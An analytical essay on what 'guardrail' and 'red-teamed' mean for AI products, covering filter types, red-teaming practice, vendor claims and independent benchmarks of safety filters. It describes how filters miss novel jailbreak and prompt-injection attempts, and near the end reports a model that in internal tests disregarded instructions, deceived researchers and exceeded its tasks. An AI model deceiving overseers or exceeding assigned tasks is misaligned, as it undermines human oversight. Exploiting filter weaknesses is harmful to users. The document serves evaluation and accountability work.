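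Other writers use the word much more narrowly. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, define guardrails as filters placed around an AI system. They say such filters may miss plausible but inaccurate medical or financial advice because it contains no banned words. De Leon insists that a guardrail "isn't just a content filter". Under De Leon's definition, Burt and colleagues' title would make little sense, because any control a company added would count as another guardrail.

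Burt and colleagues, who work for the vendor Luminos.AI, also say that people often misunderstand what guardrails can do, and that this exposes companies to legal liability. Their claim is plausible, given how much the definitions differ, but they offer no survey or court case to support it.

### Four mechanisms in the software

Engineers use the word for specific components, of which four are common in products built on language models.

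An *input filter* checks a message before the model receives it. The simplest kind compares the text with a list of forbidden words or patterns. A more flexible kind uses a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, to score how likely the message is to be harmful. The software blocks the message if the score is above a threshold the company has set.

As Krantz and Jonker explain, a lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Suppose a classifier gives a harm score of 0.60 to a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process, and 0.55 to a veiled threat against a classmate. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both messages, and a threshold of 0.7 lets both through. No threshold can block only the threat, because the harmless question has the higher score. The company would need a better classifier to get both right.

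An *output filter* does the same with the model's reply before the user sees it. It can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, which an input filter would miss. If it flags something, the software may withhold the reply, replace it with a notice or try to repair it. In the design McKinsey describes, a "checker" flags the problem and a "corrector" rewrites the text. The two repeat these steps until the reply passes or reaches a fixed limit on corrections. The developer has to decide what happens to a reply that still fails, since sending it anyway would expose the user to the problem the filter flagged.

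A *system-prompt instruction* is text that the developer adds to the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, such as "Never discuss other customers' accounts". The model generates its reply from both this text and the user's message, and no separate software step checks whether the reply obeys. In the June 2026 staff debate at dxw, critics of the word "guardrail" gave the example of an instruction in capital letters not to do "THE BAD THING", which they said amounts to "asking the AI to behave".

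A *permission check* applies to agents, AI systems that can take actions such as updating a customer's record or sending an email. When an agent requests to use a tool, ordinary software outside the model compares the request with a list of what that agent may do. If the action is on the list, the software carries it out; otherwise it refuses or passes the request to a person. De Leon stresses that the check has to come before the agent acts.

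Critics at dxw gave the case of an AI deleting a company's live database as an example of how badly these protections can fail. Suppose a developer wants to stop an agent from ever deleting customer records and can put the rule in any of the four places.

| Where the rule is | What should happen | How a record could still disappear | Can it enforce a hard stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The software blocks messages that ask for a deletion | A user words the request in a way that the filter does not recognise | Only for requests it recognises |
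| Output filter | The software blocks the agent's command to delete | The filter checks replies to the user but not commands, or misses an unusual command | Only for output it recognises, and only if it runs before the command |
| System-prompt instruction | The model declines to delete anything | The model makes a mistake, or other text in the conversation outweighs the instruction | No |
| Permission check | The database refuses because the agent's account has no right to delete | Someone gave the account too many rights, or the agent has another route to the data | Yes, for every action that has to pass through it |

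The permission check is closest to the factory rail, because nothing the model writes can change the list. It is also the crudest of the four, because it doesn't assess whether a permitted action makes sense. An agent with permission to edit records can overwrite a customer's address with nonsense. A permission check can't do much about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice either, since the only action involved is sending a reply. For harmful text, companies depend on filters and the model's own behaviour, neither of which is guaranteed to stop it.

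McKinsey says most guardrails are "fully deterministic", meaning that the same input always produces the same output, while critics at dxw say they are often non-deterministic. This apparent disagreement arises partly because dxw's examples are prompt instructions and a second AI that checks the first, while McKinsey has a wider range of techniques in mind. Determinism doesn't guarantee safety, because a deterministic filter that misses a harmful message will miss it every time, and an attacker who finds wording that gets through can reuse it.

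### Where the comparison with a rail breaks down

In December 2024 the University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announced *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods* and raised the possibility that the idea of guardrails is "over-simplistic". It looked to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways to control AI risks. Comparing AI guardrails to a steel rail hides some important differences.

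A buyer cannot see how strong an AI guardrail is. A worker can see that a section of railing is missing, and an inspector can push against the rest. A teacher who uses a school chatbot sees the same screen whether the filter behind it stops half of all harmful requests or nearly all of them. Critics at dxw noted that the probability of failure is unclear, and one reason is that engineers have no equivalent of the 200-pound load. A pound of force is the same for every railing, but there is no standard unit for how hard a prompt pushes against a filter. (How well guardrail products do in published tests is a separate matter, for later.)

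How much an AI guardrail protects people also depends on what they use the system for, whereas a balcony rail holds anyone who leans on it. If a school's homework helper and a clinic's chatbot both filter abusive language, a supplier could truthfully say that both products have guardrails. The filter may suit the homework helper but do nothing to stop the chatbot from recommending the wrong dose.

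This contrast works better for balconies than for roads. How well a road barrier protects people depends heavily on its use, since a barrier tested only with cars and pickups has not been shown to stop a 36-tonne lorry. The difference is that engineers can learn this from the barrier's published test level. I think this matters more than the solidity of steel, because an AI supplier could publish limits too.

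An AI guardrail can also share weaknesses with the system it guards, unlike a steel rail. Developers sometimes use one language model to check another's output. If the two are the same model, whatever makes the first fail may also make the second fail.

Suppose the model produces a harmful answer to 10% of harmful requests, and the guard on its own misses 10% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, 1% of harmful requests lead to a harmful answer that reaches the user. But if the guard misses 80% of this model's harmful answers because it shares the model's blind spots, the figure is 8%. In a school with 200 harmful requests a year, that is 16 harmful answers instead of two. The share that gets through is the model's failure rate multiplied by the guard's failure rate *on those same cases*, and a test of the guard alone does not measure the second rate.

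The same calculation applies to sales claims about layered guardrails. De Leon compares them to airport security, where identity checks, scanners and behavioural review catch different things. The comparison holds to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. A permission check and a text filter probably do, but two language models trained on similar data may not, even if different companies made them.

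### The case for keeping the word

Physical guardrails fail too. Defenders of the word at dxw pointed out that people can duck under or climb over a balcony rail, and that motorway barriers can give way because of corrosion or a sudden impact. A task force that reviewed crashes for the Federal Highway Administration found that a common type of end piece for steel guardrails had performance limits related to how vehicles hit it and how it had been installed. Installation can be a problem in AI too, since a customer can set up a good filter badly.

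This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks "guardrail" should mean complete protection, but a weaker one to the objection that people cannot see how strong an AI guardrail is. The task force could find those limits because crashes leave wreckage to examine. dxw's critics similarly argued that when a physical rail fails, people can usually see the damage and work out where it gave way. A message that gets past an AI filter may leave no such evidence.

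The defenders also thought it was too late to change the word "guardrail", which is already in the dictionary and which people also use for legal and constitutional oversight. An outsider who hears only the word may picture a steel rail. An engineer can avoid much of this confusion by explaining which mechanism is in place and what it cannot stop.

We don't know how many outsiders picture one. Both the critics at dxw and Burt and colleagues give good reasons why the term might mislead people, but neither group asked a sample of buyers what they thought a guardrail would stop.

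## What has been done under the name of red teaming

Red teaming started as a military exercise. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the choice of red to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which had blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for its opponent. The usual explanation is that red stood for the Soviet Union.

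In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified systems. Other agencies and companies later took up the practice. Their teams may break into a network, deceive employees or walk into a building, often without telling the defenders in advance.

According to Majumdar and colleagues, hardly anyone in AI knew about red teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, except people who had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Anthropic had used the term three months earlier, in a paper on an exercise in which several hundred crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, typed messages to a chatbot to try to "make the AI behave badly" and judged its replies. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes these crowdworkers as untrained.

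### Two contests at DEF CON

In August 2023, DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosted a large public red-teaming event. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 165,000 messages, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied language models. One task was to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to make it reveal a fake credit card number.

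*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reported that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, or less than two and a half minutes per task for anyone who tried them all. Contestants sent an average of about 74 messages each.

Mislove (2023) described the contest in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office, which had supported the event. He called it the first public assessment of its kind and put "red-teaming" in quotation marks. Sven Cattell, one of the organisers, went further in the abstract of a 2024 talk (included in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*). He called the event "misnamed" and said many people were abusing the term, "including myself". He objected that stopping a chatbot from saying bad things, or testing it for bias, involves no adversary.

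The organisers had a good reason to hold the contest. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* explains that machine learning security is hard to get into because it requires knowledge of two difficult fields. The organisers hoped a quick, enjoyable contest would draw more people in, and it may well have done so. But someone who heard only that thousands of hackers had red-teamed a model would probably not picture a beginner with two and a half minutes to work on a maths problem.

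After the contest, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published "What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?" CSET observed that in the contest, red-teaming meant prompting, which leaves out threats such as theft of the model. Google and NVIDIA had by then described much broader exercises under the same name. CSET concluded that a red-teamed model is not necessarily "both safe and secure".

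The 2024 contest was stricter. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers tested a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Staff from OLMo's safety programme judged the results, paid cash bounties and decided what to change in the model's documentation. To count as a flaw, behaviour had to significantly violate that documentation, and contestants had to show that it was statistically likely to recur. The organisers called this event Generative Red Team 2, almost the same name as the earlier, quite different contest.

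CSET (2024) returned to the conference to see whether people had started to agree. It found that "AI red-teaming" had "widely become shorthand" for adversarial testing by prompts, while most attendees with a cybersecurity background still associated "red-teaming" with breaking into networks. These are impressions from talks and conversations at one conference, and CSET did not count anything, but they are good evidence that usage varies, since the two groups attended the same event.

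### Six public cases

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) critiqued red teaming extensively in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They searched reports and news stories and found six cases they could analyse: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers, read comments sent to NIST by companies and others, and held a workshop with experts.

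The six cases used three kinds of team, each with its own blind spots:

- **Chosen experts**, in fields such as national security, law or healthcare, had the most time and freedom. Which risks they explored depended on whom the company chose.
- **Crowds**, either crowdworkers or people at a live event, spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. They tended to stick to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested.
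- **Language models** tested other language models. The software that scored the replies had often learned from existing collections of offensive text, which cover only some kinds of harm.

Only half the cases came with published examples of the harmful output testers found. Anthropic released the full set of 38,961 attacks for one of them. Every team found problems, but none of the six exercises led to a decision to withhold the model. The companies may have fixed the problems before release, but they seldom described their fixes in detail, so outsiders often could not tell.

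Feffer and colleagues also report a benefit of red-teaming: in every case, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. A company that skipped it would probably have known less about its model.

The research papers varied as much as the cases. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people define and rate differently, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with risks that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data. Fourteen covered both kinds, and two covered neither. A hospital manager who reads "red-teamed" might think of leaked patient records, which belong to the kind of risk that fewer papers studied.

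Feffer and colleagues, whose critique is subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", say that presenting red-teaming, as public sources define it, as a cure for every possible risk comes close to security theatre. They do not call the tests worthless, and they accept that companies may do more than they disclose.

They also suspect that red-teaming is more subjective and exploratory than the people who rely on it realise. As with the critics' claim about what people believe, no measurement is given to support this. The review cites a survey of staff at leading AI laboratories, in which 98% agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. Respondents may have found it easy to agree because each could picture a different exercise.

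### Thirteen ways to differ

Two years later, a much larger review, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), covered 228 pieces of work, 38 in which people did the testing and 190 that describe automated methods. It found that the instructions testers received differed along thirteen dimensions, including the harm to look for, the expertise required, the time allowed and the form of the results.

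Some testers were told to look for any bad behaviour, while others were given one risk and criteria for recognising it. Human testers worked for anything from thirty minutes to two weeks. One exercise paid people $38 for a brief session and another paid experts $2,000. The full range is probably wider, because the reviewers left out ordinary cybersecurity exercises and the 2024 critique mentions two AI companies' programmes that ran for six or seven months.

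Feffer and colleagues then tested whether instructions affect results. They took five real sets of instructions and had a language model rewrite them to name different harms with varying precision, which gave 45 versions. Using the same procedure for each version, an AI tester made 22,500 attempts in total to get a harmful reply from five language models.

The instructions changed what the tester found. Naming a different kind of harm shifted the odds of success almost as much as switching to a different model. If testers find few harms of some kind, their instructions may be part of the reason. The researchers conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions the testers received.

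Buyers could therefore see a company report fewer harmful replies than last year only because it had reworded the instructions, without improving its product. The company might not realise that the rewording was the cause.

The experiment used AI models as testers, and people may respond to instructions differently. The five target models were all publicly downloadable and mostly small, and a single AI model judged all the replies. The main patterns still held when the researchers repeated the work with a leading commercial model, first as tester and then as target.

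### Two chatbots with the same label

The table compares two hypothetical homework chatbots, both advertised as "red-teamed", at opposite ends of the range that the 2026 review found.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per tester | 30 minutes | Two weeks |
| Testers | Anyone willing | Security professionals |
| Task | Find anything harmful | Find leaks of pupils' data |
| What counts as harm | Nobody says | Written categories with criteria |
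| Target | A language model in a chat window | The finished product, connected to school records |
| Result | Each reply marked acceptable or not | A report in a fixed format |

Both makers are telling the truth. Suppose each finished product reveals another pupil's data in one of every 500 conversations. If conversations are independent, a tester who holds *n* of them has a 1 − (1 − 1/500)^*n* chance of seeing at least one leak. A tester who holds ten conversations in half an hour has a 2% chance. At the same pace, two weeks of full-time work (80 hours) allows 1,600 conversations and gives a 96% chance.

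Even the 2% figure makes Chatbot A look better than it should, because its testers tried only the language model, before anyone had connected it to school records, so it had no pupil data to leak.

Chatbot A's testing could still find problems that Chatbot B's misses. Suppose both chatbots also give dangerous dieting advice to pupils who ask about losing weight. Chatbot B's professionals are looking for data leaks and may never raise the subject in two weeks, while one of Chatbot A's testers, who can ask about anything, could find the problem in five minutes.

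These numbers are only an illustration, since real testers choose what to ask and skilled ones find flaws much faster than they would by chance. But they show how little a buyer can infer from "red-teamed" alone. If the claim is true, a person or a program at some time tried to make some version of the product, or of the model inside it, misbehave. The buyer still doesn't know who tried, for how long, what they were looking for, whether they found anything, or whether the company fixed it.

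Drawing on a workshop with people from universities, government and companies, CSET (2025) points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. It also measures security without improving it, unless somebody acts on the results. Yet according to CSET, people who hear "we will red-team this AI model for safety" often take it as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards, which is the mistake the critics fear. CSET bases "often" on experience and discussion, as nobody at the workshop had counted how many people make this mistake.

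### Who may use the word

Cattell holds that a test without an adversary isn't red teaming. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) take a more inclusive view in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, treating AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cybersecurity red teaming. They argue that attackers do not care whether a weakness is in the AI model or the ordinary software around it, and will use whichever is easier. Cybersecurity teams have adapted to new technology before, such as cloud services, and could adapt to AI too.

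Sinha and colleagues partly defend what AI red-teaming could become. They say the defining feature of red-teaming is imitating adversaries, which AI red-teaming does not yet do properly. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the AI papers reported searching the wider computer system for weaknesses or doing the planning that comes before a cybersecurity exercise, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. A product that combines a model with ordinary software needs both kinds of work.

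The paper also sets out the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that borrowing the structure of cybersecurity would impose the wrong habits on a fast-changing field. It responds that attackers will not respect the distinction. This is convincing for data theft, but less so when a chatbot gives a lonely teenager bad advice, because there may be no attacker.

In *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, a developer who built testing tools at the company Giskard defends the term "red teaming" but admits to having stretched it. The developer says that cybersecurity itself borrowed the term from the military, and that AI testers have kept its core, which is to think like an adversary. The developer objects when sellers use the label to disguise shallow work. The developer's own tools were automated ones "that we happily marketed under the red teaming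 umbrella". Such tools send a ready-made set of prompts to a model and turn the replies into a neat report. The developer considers them a useful and cheap first step, closer to a software scan than to weeks of trying to break one particular system.

This is one person's account of one company, but it is unusual evidence because critics usually have to guess why sellers choose an impressive term. Here, someone on the selling side says that it "borrows credibility from cybersecurity".

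Majumdar and colleagues think the term is used too narrowly even in cybersecurity. They see red teaming as critical thinking about a whole project, which should begin by asking whether the problem needs AI and continue until the system is retired. By that standard, a company that tests only a finished model has started too late. CSET also wants tests to cover more than the model, because an app that exchanges data with other services can fail in ways that tests of the model alone would never show.

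A buyer does need to know about the whole product, but the proposal might make matters worse as a rule for using the term "red teaming". If a planning meeting and a two-week attack could both count as red teaming, a buyer would learn even less from "red-teamed" unless the seller said which of them had taken place.

Practitioners also disagree about what red teaming is. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who create or evaluate collections of test prompts. Some treated red teaming as open-ended exploration and others as sorting outputs into categories, and their views varied with their professional backgrounds. A company whose practitioners have different backgrounds could therefore use the term inconsistently even if its marketing department played no part.

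### What public reports leave out

Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari all worked on the 2024 critique, the 2026 review and the paper that defends AI red-teaming as a form of cybersecurity, so these three papers are not independent evidence about practice. The overlap does not make their findings wrong, and CSET reached similar conclusions separately.

All the reviewers could read only published work. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft but used no internal information, say the little the public knows about AI red-teaming comes from companies' promotional material. For example, when OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in 2024, it featured red-teaming prominently on the launch page. Employees who do the testing may have signed confidentiality agreements that prevent them from discussing it.

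A company may test well and still keep the details secret. CSET acknowledges that a detailed report could help attackers or expose private data. Testing that reassures people can also protect them, and companies have a commercial reason to do it well. Gillespie and colleagues see red-teaming partly as a way to calm public fears, but they also point out that business customers want chatbots that behave predictably, and that the first company to supply them could capture the market.

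Nobody knows whether the missing evidence would make red teaming look more or less thorough. The reviews would miss both a large developer that spends months on tests it never describes and a small firm that runs a list of prompts in one afternoon and publishes only the word "red-teamed". Some published reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions, and others may leave out what organisers explained to testers in person.

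The 2026 review also cannot show how common each kind of testing is among products on sale. Automated methods make up 190 of its 228 entries largely because researchers publish papers about new methods, while a firm that sells a homework chatbot has little reason to write one. The public record does not show whether the testing of a typical "red-teamed" product is closer to the half-hour test or the two-week test.

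## What vendors claim, what they publish and what tests find

Many filter vendors offer a detection rate, which gives buyers more to check than the word "red-teamed". Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* reports that vendors routinely claim to detect 95 to 98% of attacks or more. Mindgard sells AI security services and benefits when buyers doubt filters, but another company did make a claim in that range in April 2026.

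### Claims with a number and claims without one

In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own company's filter, DKnownAI Guard, with products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. They reported that it caught 96.5% of harmful prompts and let through 90.4% of harmless ones, and they ranked it first on both measures.

The company behind DKnownAI Guard drew 1,018 prompts from eight public collections that had labelled every entry as harmful. Its reviewers checked each one and decided that 166 posed no real threat, leaving 852 harmful prompts. The ranking looks fragile once the percentages are turned back into counts. Lakera's filter blocked 95.3% of the harmful prompts, about ten fewer than DKnownAI Guard. Amazon's let through 89.8% of the harmless ones, or 149, compared with DKnownAI Guard's 150. If the reviewers had judged a few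 borderline prompts differently, another product could have come first. The company that made the filter also decided which prompts a filter ought to block, though nothing suggests that it chose labels in order to win, and it describes its method more openly than many sellers do.

The Allen Institute for AI makes WildGuard, a filter that anyone can download. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) cites an earlier result in which successful jailbreaks fell from 80% to 2.4% with WildGuard in place. In Young's own test, WildGuard caught 78% of harmful prompts. Both figures can be right, because the tests used different prompts and the earlier one counted successful attacks on a whole system, where the model behind the filter may also refuse. A buyer who saw only the 2.4% figure would need to ask which model was behind the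 filter.

Other claims include no numbers. For *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) searched in August 2024 for tools that filter a language model's inputs and outputs. They found 13 and read the sellers' websites, documentation and brochures. All 13 sellers claimed to defend against prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into text the model reads.

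The researchers could test only seven of the tools, because most vendors of proprietary tools did not take part. On 500 prompts written or collected for the study, the tools caught between 13% and 84% of the malicious ones. The lowest figure was for one of two scanners in the same product. The tool that caught 84% also blocked 68% of harmless prompts and took 29 seconds per prompt. All of these tools had the same tick for "prompt injection" in a table of claimed features.

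HubSpot, which sells business software, has had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents, a procedure called penetration testing. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, found no published method or results for that test, so buyers learn only that it took place, as with the "red-teamed" chatbots.

### What developers publish about their agents

Staufer and colleagues catalogued 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for public information on each agent in eight fields about safety and testing, and found none for 135 of the 240 fields. Agents for business workflows had the most gaps (66% of fields), followed by agents that operate a web browser (60%) and chat products (44%). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

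The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system card, a developer's report on how it tested a system and what it found. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers jailbreaks, false statements, fairness and help with biological or chemical weapons, among other subjects, so readers can see which failures OpenAI looked for.

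A field can be blank even if the product was tested, because the researchers counted only public information about the agent itself. A developer could have tested the underlying model thoroughly and still have a blank, though a test of the model alone leaves out the tools, memory and permissions that the agent adds. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

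Different kinds of sellers also meant different things by "safety". The leading AI laboratories wrote about catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Sellers of business platforms used the word mainly for data security and compliance with standards, and often left the customer to set up guardrails. A manager who compared the safety pages of a laboratory and a business platform could find both reassuring without noticing that they covered different risks.

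Outsiders who discover a weakness may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors on reports of security flaws. It found that 36% had no policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Vendors that did address AI usually accepted reports that someone could copy a model by questioning it (90%), but seldom accepted reports of jailbreaks (27%) or of false statements by the model (17%). The reason may be practical, since a company can fix a data leak more easily than it can stop every problematic prompt. But a vendor can still advertise protection against jailbreaks while refusing reports of successful ones.

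Some testing has had visible consequences. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

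Unlike the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, these tests stopped a launch. A company backs up its claim to take safety seriously when it gives up a product it was about to sell. But "the bar" is also a loose term. The public learned that one model fell short of it, but not where the bar is or how far the models on sale exceed it.

### Tests of the filters themselves

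Young, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten filters that anyone can download on 1,445 prompts, most from public collections and 145 of them new. The best filter overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young concludes that all ten filters did substantially worse on new prompts and that published scores may mislead buyers.

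The two sets had different proportions of harmless prompts, which complicates the comparison. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through will therefore score well on the public set without catching much. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of how each filter did on harmful prompts alone.

| Filter | Correct on all prompts, public and then new | Harmful prompts caught, public and then new |
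|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0%, then 33.8% | About 90%, then 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1%, then 41.5% | About 84%, then 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2%, then 49.7% | About 50%, then 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1%, then 24.8% | 21–22%, then 19–27% |

(The last column gives ranges because Young does not report how each filter treated the ten harmless new prompts. The harmless prompts listed by source also add up to 100 more than the stated total, but the published scores fit the total.)

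By this calculation, LlamaGuard-3-8B did about equally badly on both sets, and its apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the mixture. The drops for Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B are real and very large. This is worse for buyers than a general decline would be, because these two models scored best on the public prompts and buyers would have been most likely to choose them.

Young suspects that some filters learned from the public prompts during training, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts may instead have been harder, since Young wrote them for the study and may have favoured kinds of attack that seemed likely to work. The small sample does not explain the drop of 57 percentage points, because the margin of error with 145 prompts is only about 8 points.

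Two of the ten filters sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them, a failure few buyers would imagine. Young's software detected such answers in 13.6% of one filter's responses and 11.1% of the other's.

Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Any buyer who wants independent evidence about those services faces the same obstacle.

The mix of malicious and harmless prompts was also misleading in the study by Palit and Woods. Of their 500 prompts, 75.8% were malicious, so a program that blocked everything would have been 75.8% accurate. The most accurate security tool scored 74.6% on the same prompts. Palit and Woods warned against relying on accuracy alone, but they also wrote that all the tools detected attacks better on a second, public collection, which had more harmless prompts than malicious ones. One tool's accuracy rose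 from 67% to 76% on that collection, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 60% to 41%.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* covers the filters built into three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that could benefit if those filters looked weak. The researchers set every filter to its strictest level and finished testing before 10 March 2025. They used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 harmful ones from a public benchmark. All the harmful prompts had already worked as jailbreaks elsewhere.

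On the first platform, the filter on incoming messages blocked 65 of the 123 harmful prompts and one of the 1,000 harmless ones. The second platform's filter blocked 112 harmful prompts and six harmless ones. The third's blocked 114 harmful prompts, two more than the second's, but also 131 harmless ones. Of those harmless prompts, 95 were mathematics questions, so the filter would be a poor choice for a homework helper at that setting.

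The filters on outgoing replies caught only two harmful replies on the first platform, one on the second and none on the third. In many cases the model had already refused to answer, so the filter had nothing to catch. A customer may be safer than the filter's score suggests because the model itself is cautious. The customer would lose that protection by switching to a less cautious model, even with the same filter.

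The consultancy Wavestone took the opposite approach and left every product on its default settings. Its undated *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* reports that the filters of Amazon, Google and Microsoft each blocked 95 to 97% of the attack prompts generated by an automated tool. On a separate set of prompts, two other products flagged everything as malicious and a third, LLM Guard, flagged nothing. About a third of that set was malicious, so a filter that flagged everything would score 50% on F1, a common measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. Someone who saw only that score might think the filter was half as good as a perfect one, even though it would make a chatbot unusable.

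In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters on messages about particular fields, such as finance, law and education. They collected more than 150 real policies and had AI models write over 100,000 examples, some of which broke the rules. Two of the researchers work for Virtue AI, a security company. Results for the same filter varied widely by field. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 caught 76% of the unsafe messages about cybersecurity, 23% of those about education and 3% of those about European data protection law. A smaller filter from IBM caught 84% in education, but about a quarter of the messages it flagged there were harmless.

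Several products appear in more than one of these studies, with very different results.

| Product | Wavestone | Palit and Woods | Kang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure filters | 95–97% | 36–48% | 0–13%, depending on the field | No figure in the text, but lower than the others |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 95–97% | – | 27–80%, depending on the field | No figure in the text |
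| Lakera Guard | – | 50–71% | – | 95.3% |
| LLM Guard | 0% | 41–60% | – | – |

The figures are shares of harmful or malicious prompts caught. They can't be read as a ranking, because vendors may have updated their products between tests and the tests covered different things. Microsoft's service, for example, has one check for attacks on a model and another for categories of harmful content, and Palit and Woods tested the first. Many of the messages that Kang and colleagues used concern matters such as insider trading or cheating in exams, which a filter for hate speech and violence isn't designed to catch.

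But a seller could truthfully quote any of the numbers in a given row. The same Microsoft product line could be advertised as "blocks at least 95% of attacks" or "misses every harmful message about finance", and a published test would support either claim. Vague words are therefore only part of the problem, because readers also need a description of the test to interpret a percentage.

### What a filter that catches 95% does in use

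Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and a school's pupils send 20 such requests in a term. If each request has the same chance of being caught, independently of the others, the probability that the filter catches all 20 is 0.95^20, or 36%. The probability that at least one gets through is 64%.

The 64% figure assumes that the 20 attempts are independent, so it may be too high or too low. If a pupil sends identical text 20 times and the filter always treats identical text alike, either all 20 requests get through or none do, and the chance of any failure is 5%. A pupil who learns from each refusal may have a much higher chance than 64% of getting a request through.

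The average can also hide gaps. A filter that catches everything on 19 subjects and nothing on a twentieth scores 95% on a test that covers all 20 equally, but it offers no protection to a pupil interested in the twentieth. The results by field from Kang and colleagues suggest that such gaps are common.

False alarms matter more than buyers might expect, because most messages are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It would block 95 harmful messages and 1,998 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 20 blocked messages would be harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, about 98% of the prompts the same filter blocked would be harmful.

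Applying Unit 42's measured rates to the same 100,000 messages gives the following results.

| Filter on incoming messages | Harmful messages caught, of 100 | Harmless messages blocked, of 99,900 | Share of blocked messages that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 53 | 100 | 35% |
| Platform 2 | 91 | 599 | 13% |
| Platform 3 | 93 | 13,087 | 0.7% |

These projections are rough. Unit 42 included harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer mistakes. But staff reviewing 13,000 blocked messages to find 93 harmful ones would probably stop looking carefully or ask for a laxer setting. With a laxer setting, the school would have a different filter from the one Unit 42 tested, under the same name.

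### When a protection covers less than its name suggests

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations than in short ones. Young and Unit 42 used only single prompts, so their tests could not have detected this. Kang and colleagues did test conversations and found that filters were more reliable on them than on single requests. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI was describing how its model's own behaviour can weaken over a long exchange, whereas Kang and colleagues tested separate filters on fairly short, artificial conversations. Single-prompt tests are little help in predicting what will happen when a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot for hours, which is the situation OpenAI described.

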